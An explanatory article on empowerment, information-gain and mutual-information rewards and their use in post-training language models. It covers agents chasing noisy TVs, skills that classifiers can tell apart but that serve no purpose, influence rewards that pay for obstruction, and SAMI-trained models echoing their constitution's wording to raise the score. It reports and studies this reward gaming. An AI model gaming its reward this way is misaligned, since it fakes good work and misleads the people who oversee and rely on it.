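# What information-theoretic intrinsic rewards teach language models in post-training

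## What are empowerment, information gain and mutual-information rewards?

Empowerment, information gain and mutual-information rewards score an agent's behaviour with quantities from information theory, the mathematics of signals. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Usually the reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game or a correct answer to a sum. These three are intrinsic rewards, which come from the agent's own experience or predictions, without any judgement of whether the task went well. Researchers first built such rewards for simulated agents and robots. More recently they have applied them to language models in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions,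 reasons or acts.

Information rewards are attractive largely because they need neither human ratings nor automatic checkers, which post-training relies on. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) object that ratings are expensive and that much of what an intelligent system does has no checkable answer. An information reward instead measures a statistical link, for example between a question and a reply, which can be strong whether the reply is good or bad. It is therefore an open question whether a model trained on such a link will learn to help people, talk at length, develop odd habits, or seek influence.

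### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about an outcome Y in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict. Ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

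I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners and half are experts, and every reply is either plain or technical. Beginners get a plain reply nine times in ten, and experts get a technical one nine times in ten. Across all users the two styles are equally common, so the entropy of the reply style, H(Y), is 1 bit. Knowing whether the user is a beginner or an expert reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between user type and style is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the style didn't depend on the type of user.

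If the chatbot did the reverse, mostly giving beginners the technical reply and experts the plain one, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, because the formula doesn't account for which style suits whom.

Pointwise mutual information is the same quantity for a single pair of outcomes, log₂(p(y given x) / p(y)). It compares how likely the reply is for this user with how likely it is in general. For a beginner, a plain reply scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a technical reply scores log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits. Weighted nine to one, these scores average 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. Training has to score replies one at a time, so the reward is usually this pointwise version.

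Conditional mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related when a third is held fixed. Nam and colleagues fix the request ("Explain random variables") and vary the person making it, who might have a doctorate in mathematics or be in seventh grade. The quantity then measures how much the reply depends on the person, beyond its dependence on the request.

### Information gain

Apply the same arithmetic to beliefs and the result is information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something hidden. An agent starts with probabilities for the possible answers, observes something, and revises them. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short), which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

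D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of an agent's new belief P from its old belief Q. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P moves away from Q. Suppose a tutoring program gives even odds that a pupil prefers lectures or hands-on activities, and a remark by the pupil moves the odds to 90 to 10 in favour of lectures. The gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, its average information gain over everything it might observe equals the mutual information between the hidden fact (here, the pupil's preference) and the observation (the remark).

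In active inference, a framework from neuroscience, an agent weighs expected information gain together with a term for the outcomes it prefers. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that removing this term leaves pure information seeking.

An information-gain reward can be positive even when the program's belief becomes less accurate. In the tutoring example, the program gains 0.53 bits even if the pupil actually prefers hands-on activities. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes rewards that use the true user type from rewards that use only the classifier's confidence. One reward of the first kind is the change in the log of the probability given to the true type. For the same pupil, it is +0.85 bits if they prefer lectures and −2.32 bits if they prefer hands-on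 activities. Here, a grounded reward means an information reward checked against a true answer or a true user trait. The check requires knowing the truth during training, which is easy with simulated users and harder with real ones.

Certainty rewards are related but separate. They reward a model for confidence in its own output, meaning low entropy in a single distribution, and don't require a second variable that the output carries information about.

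### Channel capacity and empowerment

A communication channel turns a signal sent, X, into a signal received, Y, perhaps with errors. For example, a channel might carry one of two signals per use and swap it for the other 10% of the time. If the sender uses both signals equally often, the mutual information between X and Y is 0.53 bits per use. If the sender transmits the same signal nine times in ten, it falls to 0.21 bits, because the receiver could mostly guess the signal anyway. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying how often each signal is used, here 0.53 bits. It therefore depends only on the channel, not on how a particular sender uses it.

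Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's own body and surroundings as such a channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" whatever its sensors register n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment = max over p(actions) of I(actions; later sensor state)

An agent with no control over what it senses has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably step in four directions from the middle of an open grid has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Later work often replaces the sensor reading with the state of the environment, so the agent no longer has to sense its own effects.

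Empowerment is high only when the reachable outcomes are varied and the agent's actions determine which one occurs. A slot machine's outcomes vary, but the player can't control them, so pulling the lever adds no empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment to mobility in the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is, other things equal, better off. They also noted that empowerment doesn't depend on whether an ability is useful. If a creature living in total darkness gains the ability to emit a flash that it can see, its empowerment rises whether or not the flash benefits it.

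Empowerment measures what an agent could change, whether or not it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, and an unused corkscrew still adds to its owner's empowerment. Strictly speaking, an agent cannot maximise its empowerment in a given situation, because the situation determines it. But as Belikov points out, the agent can move to situations where its empowerment is high and learn to use more of it there.

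Computing a maximum over all possible behaviour is hard, and observed behaviour covers only a small part of the possibilities. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore introduced effective empowerment, which measures the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent follows, without taking the maximum. (A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.) The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The measure sums this mutual information over the whole interaction, giving later moments less weight.

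A wall panel with two buttons shows the difference. The left button always turns on a red lamp, and the right button always turns on a green one.

| How the person uses the panel | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Presses each button half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Presses left nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Always presses left | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Any habit, but both buttons now light the red lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |

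The person who always presses left may simply like red. Her empowerment is unchanged, but her effective empowerment is the same as that of someone whose panel is broken. An assistant can therefore raise a person's effective empowerment either by improving what the buttons do or by changing how the person presses them.

Self-empowerment measures the influence of the AI's own actions, while human empowerment measures the influence of the person it assists. The two use the same formula but have very different safety implications. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses self-empowerment to evaluate what an agent can do, not as a training reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses human empowerment to train a coding assistant.

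Neither version takes into account what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adds two quantities that do. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Goal attainment is the probability that a person pursuing a goal reaches it. Only goal attainment measures success, and it is not an information quantity.

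### A language model as a policy

To apply these rewards to a language model, researchers must define what counts as a situation and an action. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It is therefore already a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions. Wan and colleagues treat a whole turn of conversation as an action, and part of the situation, the user's type, is hidden from the model. Ellis and colleagues treat the program text as the situation and the assistant's suggested code as its action. The programmer then accepts or rejects the suggestion and types something.

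What the reward measures depends on how the later state is defined. If the later state is just the transcript, a model counts as affecting the world whenever it writes an unusual word. If it includes a person's decisions, influence over the transcript can become influence over the person.

### How training turns a score into behaviour

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies example replies, and training raises the probability of each one by minimising −log π(y given x), where π is the model, x the prompt and y the example. The model learns to imitate these examples and receives no reward.

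Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a reward. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring one reply is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. The language model then trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, subject to a KL penalty:

maximise: average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

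Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one way to do such training when a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking an answer. The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply's score is compared with the group average. If two of eight replies are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The simplest version subtracts this average from each score, giving +0.75 for correct replies and −0.25 for wrong ones. An update of limited size then makes the correct replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight replies score the same, the model learns nothing from that group.

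Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function and every probability is conditional on the prompt. Only the difference between the two terms counts: relative to the reference model, the chosen reply should do better than the rejected one. Training can achieve that even while both replies become less likely, provided the rejected one loses proportionally more. The pairs normally come from human judges. Nam and colleagues make them without judges, by letting the model answer the right prompt for the chosen reply and an unrelated prompt for the rejected one.

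A reward selects for a behaviour when training makes that behaviour more likely because it scores well. The model need not want the reward or know what it is. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a 70% probability to "yes" being the right answer and 30% to "no". Imitation would preserve that split, whereas GRPO pushes the model towards answering "yes" every time, because that earns the most reward on average.

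What the model already does sets the starting point. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30%, and only B earns a reward, of 1. With β at 1, B rises to 54%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 76%. But a reply that the reference model writes once in a million tries would, for the same reward and β at 0.5, still turn up only about seven times in a million. A reply it never writes stays at zero. In practice the limit is tighter still, since methods such as GRPO can reinforce only the replies that the model happens to produce during training.

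An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that a model can improve when trained on random rewards, and that the size of the gain depends on the starting model. Two checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2 trained on the same replies with the same random rewards, which carried no information about the quality of the answers. On one set of replies, one checkpoint gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the other 0.6. On a second set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. A better benchmark score after training with an intrinsic reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward itself taught the model anything, unless the same model has also trained on a meaningless reward for comparison.

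### Which model does the scoring

The examples above used known probabilities. For real text, nobody knows how often a given reply occurs in general, so a model has to estimate it.

One option is to take the probabilities from a language model. Nam and colleagues define their reward with the frozen reference model's probabilities because they suspect that a model scoring its own replies during training could raise its reward by shifting its probabilities without meaningfully changing what it writes. Shah and colleagues instead score with the model in training. They put a strategy variable, an arbitrary label such as "Strategy 3", before the prompt and reward replies that are more likely under that label than on average across all labels. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) also uses the model in training, in this case to link replies to a written set of principles.

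The other option is a contrastive estimate. A network sees one genuine pair, such as a reply with its own prompt, among several mismatched ones, and learns to pick it out. The better it does, the more information the pair must share. The standard version, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information that can't exceed log₂ N bits with N candidates. With a single mismatched pair, the bound is therefore at most 1 bit, even if the true mutual information is much higher. Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment as the difference between two contrastive scores, one that includes the agent's action and one that leaves it out. In small puzzle worlds where they could also calculate the true value, the rank correlation between estimate and truth was 0.80 to 0.94. They could not check the estimate this way for web browsing or open conversation, where the true value can't be calculated.

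The table sorts the rewards by the link each one measures. The last two columns matter most for safety because they show who could change the score and whose estimate it depends on.

| Quantity | Variables linked | Who controls or holds each | What computes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt–reply information (Nam and colleagues) | Prompt, or user's background, and reply | User supplies the prompt and background; model writes the reply | Frozen reference model |
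| Principle–reply information (*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*) | Written principles and reply | Developer sets the principles; model writes the reply | Model in training |
| Strategy–reply information (Shah and colleagues) | Strategy variable and reply | Training program draws the label at random; model writes the reply | Model in training |
| Information gain about the user (Wan and colleagues) | User's type and conversation | User holds the type; user and model both write the conversation | Fixed classifier, with the true type in grounded versions |
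| Self-empowerment (Song and colleagues; a measurement, not a reward) | AI's action and later state | AI chooses the action; the environment responds | Contrastive networks fitted to the agent's record |
| Human empowerment in games (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*) | Person's action and later state | Person chooses the action; assistant and environment shape the result | Contrastive networks fitted during play |
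| Human empowerment in coding (Ellis and colleagues) | Programmer's next token and later text | Programmer types the token; programmer and assistant write what follows | Pre-trained language model |
| Goal revelation (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues; a measurement, not a reward) | Person's goal and course of events | Person holds the goal; person and assistant produce the events | Exact calculation from assumed odds on each goal |

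## What did these rewards make earlier agents and dialogue systems do?

In mazes, video games and robot simulators, these rewards often led agents to behave sensibly without any score for the task. But some agents earned a high reward while doing nothing useful. Separate work in 2016 applied mutual information to chatbots, which at the time tended to give the same few replies to everything.

### Empowerment: keeping options open

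Exact empowerment is expensive to compute. The standard algorithm works through every action sequence and every state, so its cost grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a guessing task. One network proposes actions. Another, the decoder, sees the situations before and after and guesses which actions came between:

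I(actions; later state) ≥ H(actions) + average of log₂ q(actions given both situations)

Here q is the probability the decoder gives to the actions the agent took. If an agent picks one of four directions at random and the decoder always identifies it, the estimate is 2 + 0 = 2 bits. If walls surround the agent and every move leaves it in place, the decoder can do no better than 1/4, and the estimate is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A poor decoder makes the estimate too low, never too high. In rooms small enough for the exact calculation, the estimates closely matched the true values, even though the system saw only pixels.

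The agent looked five steps ahead and moved to wherever its estimated empowerment was highest. In an empty room it went to the centre, and in a pair of rooms it went near the doors. Empowerment was low around a box the agent couldn't move and high around one it could. When a door was locked, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to hold the lava back, and in another simulation it learned to escape a predator. It got no reward for surviving, but avoiding lava and predators left it with more places to go.

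These estimates assume that the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) showed that this can make an agent too cautious. They built a grid in which half the squares allow only sideways moves and half only up-and-down moves, and a wrong move leads to a trap. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed plan soon loses track of which kind of square it is on. By the fixed-plan measure, the safest place is a narrow corridor at the edge, but an agent that checks its square before each step can cross the open area safely. In a larger four-room grid with random pushes, an agent could reliably reach about 5 destinations with fixed plans and about 46 with plans that reacted to each push.

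Belikov warns that an empowerment-driven agent may get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, much as some people get hooked on computer games. In another of his examples, a robot that watches cards and can write in a notebook earns the most reward by writing random symbols, because they are unpredictable but can be read afterwards. A chatbot's transcript is like this notebook. Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the problem and proposes environments where actions use up energy, so that an agent can't keep doing the same thing forever.

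Recent work often uses empowerment alongside a task reward to help agents explore. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, notes that adding an exploration bonus to the reward can make the agent learn a different policy from the one the task calls for. In Kobayashi's method, the agent instead samples several actions from its task policy and favours those with higher estimated empowerment.

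### Information gain, curiosity and the noisy TV

An empowered agent can be content with a small area that it controls well. Information gain pushes it towards what it doesn't yet know. VIME, which Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced in *VIME*, rewards an agent for changes in its beliefs about how its surroundings work. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each connection in the network has a mean and a spread instead of a single value, so the network as a whole represents a belief, including how uncertain it is. The reward at each step is

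task reward + η × D(new belief ‖ old belief)

where η sets the weight on exploration.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks that gave no reward until the agent succeeded, such as getting a car out of a valley or swinging a pole upright. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded. Agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. On tasks with more frequent rewards, the team also tried adding random noise to the reward. This didn't help, so VIME's benefit probably came from the information in its reward. When η, the weight on that reward, was too high, the agent explored at the expense of the task.

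Belief updates take a lot of computation for images, so other researchers measured surprise by prediction error, which takes less. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets a larger reward the further off its prediction is. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pointed out that an agent predicting raw pixels could watch leaves moving in the wind indefinitely. To avoid this, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from two successive frames. The network's internal features need to keep only the information that helps it infer the action, and the agent predicts those features instead of pixels.

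Trained on this reward alone, an agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying meant seeing less of the game. It stopped at a pit that took 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. When Pathak and colleagues continued training the agent on the third level, it got stuck at a hard spot where everything within reach was already familiar. It then received almost no reward, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98.

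Burda, Edwards and colleagues (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward. Using the same kind of features, their agent scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest this is because people design games to reward good play with new things to see. In some games, a curious agent did worse than a random one. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, neither gained anything by winning a point, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

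The best-known failure of curiosity is the "noisy TV". Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. Each press brought an unpredictable picture and therefore another reward. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some eventually did. Better predictions wouldn't have helped, because even a perfect model can't predict a random outcome.

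True information gain should resist this trap. An agent's uncertainty about its next observation O splits into two parts:

H(O) = H(O given Z) + I(O; Z)

Z is the hidden fact the agent is trying to learn. The first term is noise that remains even if the agent knows Z, and the second is the expected information gain. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the first toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.72 bits are noise and 0.28 bits are information about the coin. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next toss still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but only 0.007 bits of it are information about the coin. A reward for surprise would therefore be as large as before, while a reward for information gain would be close to zero.

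The protection depends on what Z is. The information gain runs out if Z is the coin's fixed bias, but not if Z is how each toss landed, because every toss gives the agent something new to learn. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. If Z is the number that comes up, every throw yields log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, so an agent with that reward could keep throwing dice forever.

Pathak and colleagues' features ignore noise that the agent can't affect. When white noise covered 40% of the view, their agent still always reached its goal, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this approach fails if the agent has a remote control for a TV showing noise, because the noise then depends on the agent's actions.

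In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) rewarded agents for learning progress, which is how far the model's prediction error has fallen since its last update. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They tested it in a version of the car-in-a-valley task with an extra action that froze the car and filled its sensors with random readings. With that action available, the share of possible states that an agent visited fell from 91% to 13% under Pathak and colleagues' method, and from 77% to 67% under learning progress. The learning-progress agent was less affected by noise, but it explored less than the other agent when there was no noise to avoid.

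### Skill discovery: behaviour that a classifier can recognise

Gregor and colleagues also used mutual information to teach an agent a repertoire. The method, VIC, gives the agent a random label at the start of each attempt. When the attempt ends, a classifier sees the final position and guesses the label, and the agent earns

reward = log₂ q(label given final position) − log₂ p(label)

With 30 equally likely labels, a confident correct guess gives a reward of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and a guess no better than chance gives 0. To get a high average reward, the agent must end up somewhere different for each label. In a grid world, the agent learned to travel to different places for different labels.

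A later version dropped the explicit labels and instead tried to identify the agent's own choices. In a small world with three movable blocks, the agent learned to push them into about 1,200 distinguishable arrangements. In another test, its actions changed which two digits appeared on a screen, while the handwriting varied at random. The agent learned to reach almost all of the 100 possible pairs of digits and ignored the handwriting, which it couldn't control. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased when the environment involves chance, so training can settle on a worse set of skills.

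*Diversity is All You Need* (2018), by Eysenbach and colleagues, introduced DIAYN, which became the standard method. It differs from VIC in asking the classifier to recognise the skill from states along the way, not only from the last one. With Z as the label, S as the state and A as the action, it maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A given S) − I(A; Z given S)

The first term makes skills recognisable from the states they lead to. The second keeps actions varied. The third discourages skills that differ only in their actions and have no visible effect on the state. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run forwards, run backwards and flip. On several benchmark tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

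However, skills can be recognisable without being useful. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a circle divided into thin wedges, one per label, and takes a tiny step into the right wedge each time. A good classifier can identify every skill perfectly, even though the agent has barely moved. Similarly, a robot could wave its arms in a different pattern for each label. Less extreme examples occur in practice. In a navigation test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), none of the DIAYN skills shown reached the goal, because there were too many ways for skills to differ that had nothing to do with reaching it.

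The reward can also discourage exploration. When a VIC agent enters a new area, the classifier hasn't yet learned which label leads there, so it predicts the label poorly and the reward drops. The agent then learns to stay in familiar areas. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) compared several methods of this family and supported earlier criticism that they explore poorly and depend heavily on the environment.

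*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2022) analyses which tasks such skills can serve. If each policy is described by the share of time it spends in each state, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. For any reward that depends only on the state, some corner of this shape is a best policy. Maximising mutual information produces skills at corners far from the average of all the skills. This never takes more skills than there are states, but the shape can have many more corners than states. With three states and six corners, for example, three skills are enough to maximise the information, which leaves three corners without a skill.

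Every skill the method learns is therefore the best one for some reward, but for many rewards the best skill isn't in the set. The average of the skills is still the best starting point for learning a new task when an adversary chooses the task, if the penalty for adapting grows with the KL divergence from that starting point. This supports using the skills as preparation for further training, but not expecting the right skill to be among them already. Shah and colleagues' strategy variable applies the same idea to language models.

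### Causal influence on other agents

The agents described so far all acted on objects. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) instead rewarded agents for affecting one another. At each step, the first agent's reward is the KL divergence between the second agent's action probabilities given what the first actually did and their average over everything the first could have done. For example, if the second agent goes left with a probability of 90% after the first agent's actual action, but 50% on average, the reward is 0.53 bits. Averaged over time, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

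The agents played two games about shared resources, where they also earned an ordinary task reward for collecting apples. In one game, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a river. In the other, apples grew back only if the agents didn't pick them all. Groups with the influence reward collected more apples in total than groups without it.

One agent developed a signal by moving only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that an apple was nearby, even one outside their view. In further experiments, agents could also send symbols that had no direct effect on the game. The influence reward led them to use the symbols more consistently, and the agents that others influenced most tended to collect more apples.

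The formula rewards helping and obstructing equally, since blocking another agent's path also changes what it does. Jaques and colleagues argue that the messages were helpful because listeners were pursuing apples and could ignore any message, so a speaker could influence them only by sending useful information. Belikov describes a hypothetical case without that check, in which two agents are rewarded only for control over each other's messages. One can send random symbols and the other can send back a predictable answer to each, which earns both the maximum reward for an exchange with no content.

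### Mutual information against "I don't know"

The chatbots of the mid-2010s learned to predict the next line of dialogue from film subtitles or Twitter threads. They answered a great many messages with "I don't know", because that reply is fairly likely after almost anything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, chose replies by a weighted form of pointwise mutual information instead:

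score = log p(reply given message) − λ log p(reply)

Suppose someone asks "Where are you going?" The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 after this question and 0.008 in general. It gives "To the station" a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 in general. Likelihood alone favours "I don't know" by ten to one, but with λ at 1 and base-2 logs, "I don't know" scores 0.3 bits and "To the station" scores 6.6.

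The subtraction also raises the score of ungrammatical text, which is rare too. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words and added an explicit bonus for length. They also tried generating a list of replies in the usual way and ranking them partly by how well each reply predicted the message. Neither method changed the model's training. On Twitter conversations, the ranking method produced about two and a half times as many distinct word pairs for the same amount of text. BLEU, a score for overlap with human replies, rose from 4.31 to 5.22. The scoring formula included a length bonus, so longer replies from this system wouldn't show that mutual information favours length.

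Later that year, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used mutual information as a training reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other. Half the reward's weight was on the mutual information between a reply and what came before it, divided by length to reduce the effect of word count. The other half penalised replies that invited a dull answer or repeated the speaker's previous turn. The team measured how varied the wording was and how many turns a simulated conversation lasted before it became dull or repetitive.

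| System | Average turns | Distinct words per word generated | Distinct word pairs per word generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood training | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning with the combined reward | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Human judges found little difference between single replies. They preferred the reinforcement-learning system's reply 40% of the time and the mutual-information system's 36% of the time, and the rest were ties. When they compared whole conversations, they preferred the reinforcement-learning system 72% of the time and the mutual-information system 12% of the time. The combined reward also made conversations last longer. The penalties for dullness and repetition may account for much of these gains, since the experiment didn't separate them from the mutual-information term.

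These results come from older, small models that had no training in following instructions. Before training with these rewards, they gave the same bland reply to almost everything, so almost any reward for specific replies was likely to improve them. A modern assistant already responds to what the user asked, so the same reward would start from different behaviour.

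## Does tying a reply to its prompt make it more helpful?

Later methods, such as SAMI and MIPO, apply the same idea to much more capable models. SAMI links replies to written principles, while MIPO links them to the prompt or to facts about the user. Both make replies fit their context more closely. This helps when the context should change the answer, but sometimes the context shouldn't change it.

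### SAMI: linking replies to principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) describes SAMI, a method meant to teach a model to follow principles without anyone rating its replies. First, a language model writes principles, such as "be concise", and their opposites, which a program combines at random into short lists called constitutions. The model in training answers each question under two different constitutions, and SAMI computes how likely the model is to write each reply under each constitution. The loss is small when each reply is much more likely under the constitution it was written under than under the other.

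For example, suppose a summary has a probability of 0.03 under "be concise", the principle that produced it, and 0.01 under "be thorough". The first probability is 75% of their sum, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the summary were equally likely under both, the loss would be −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A second term compares the two replies under a single constitution. Reducing both terms raises a lower bound on the conditional mutual information between constitution and reply, given the question.

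Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a model that had not been taught to follow instructions, in three rounds. Each round started again from the original model but used replies from the previous round's model. Even the last round took only six updates on 768 examples. GPT-4 then judged which of two replies better followed a constitution asking for helpful and harmless answers. The trained model beat the original on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harmlessness questions. It beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version on 54% and 57%.

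Replies grew longer during training, and GPT-4 tends to favour long replies. To correct for this, Fränken and colleagues calculated one win rate for cases where the trained model's reply was longer and another for the rest, then averaged them. The figures above include this correction, which accounts for whether a reply was longer but not by how much. In a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, the principles included brevity and the summaries got shorter. The trained model beat the original 71% of the time but beat the instruction-tuned version only 47% of the time.

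The method also helped a model follow principles it had not trained on. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on varied principles for summaries, such as using emojis or talking like a pirate. When it reasoned before writing, its summaries beat the original model's 68% of the time on principles from its training and 67% of the time on new ones.

Some of the sample replies mention or echo the model's constitution. When a user asked for pranks to play with a pen, the trained model began by explaining what "the constitution" did not allow, although the user hadn't mentioned one. It then suggested harmless pranks, which was still more useful than the original model's flat refusal. When another user wanted a pumpkin pie recipe, the model promised a "detailed and insightful" one, repeating the wording of its principles. Such phrases are an easy way to raise the score, because they are likely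 under one constitution and unlikely under others, whether or not the recipe is any better. In a third sample, the trained model repeated the original model's mistake of treating all wild dogs as dingoes. The loss does not penalise a false statement that is equally likely under both constitutions.

Training for too long made the model write gibberish, so Fränken and colleagues kept the number of updates small.

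### MIPO: pairing a prompt with the wrong reply

SAMI needs principles that are separate from the question, so Nam and colleagues designed MIPO to work with any prompt. It uses the judge-free pairs described earlier, in which the rejected reply is the model's answer to an unrelated prompt. If the prompt is "How do I boil an egg?", the rejected reply might be about the French Revolution. DPO then trains the model on these pairs as if a person had chosen the preferred replies.

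A second version deals with personalisation. The model writes the chosen reply from a prompt that contains a question and a description of the user. It writes the rejected reply from the same question with another user's description, or with none. The two replies then differ only in how the model took the user into account.

In both versions, the score that best separates chosen from rejected replies is

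log [ p(reply given the right context) / p(reply overall) ]

with both probabilities taken from the frozen base model. This is pointwise mutual information. Nobody has to calculate it, because DPO fits it implicitly by learning to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

Suppose a user says she is a nurse and asks how to sleep better. One reply recommends blackout curtains for sleeping after night shifts, while another recommends regular hours and no coffee in the evening.

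| Reply | Probability for this user | Probability overall | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: curtains after night shifts | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Generic: regular hours, no late coffee | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.26 bits |

The specific reply scores about 16 times as much as the generic one, but the nurse never said that she works nights. If she works days, the generic reply is better, but it still gets the same lower score.

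When training maximizes the score with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by its ratio raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, the specific reply goes from 0.02 to 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 before rescaling, and the generic one goes from 0.30 to 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. The specific reply was 15 times rarer than the generic one and is now slightly more common. Nam and colleagues set β at 0.1, which raises each ratio to the tenth power. A model trained all the way to this optimum would almost never produce the generic reply, but they stopped well short of it, usually after one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

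InfoPO (*InfoPO*, 2025) and RMiPO (*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, 2026) use mutual information to learn from human preference data, so their rewards are not purely intrinsic.

### Personalisation gains, and what the judges measured

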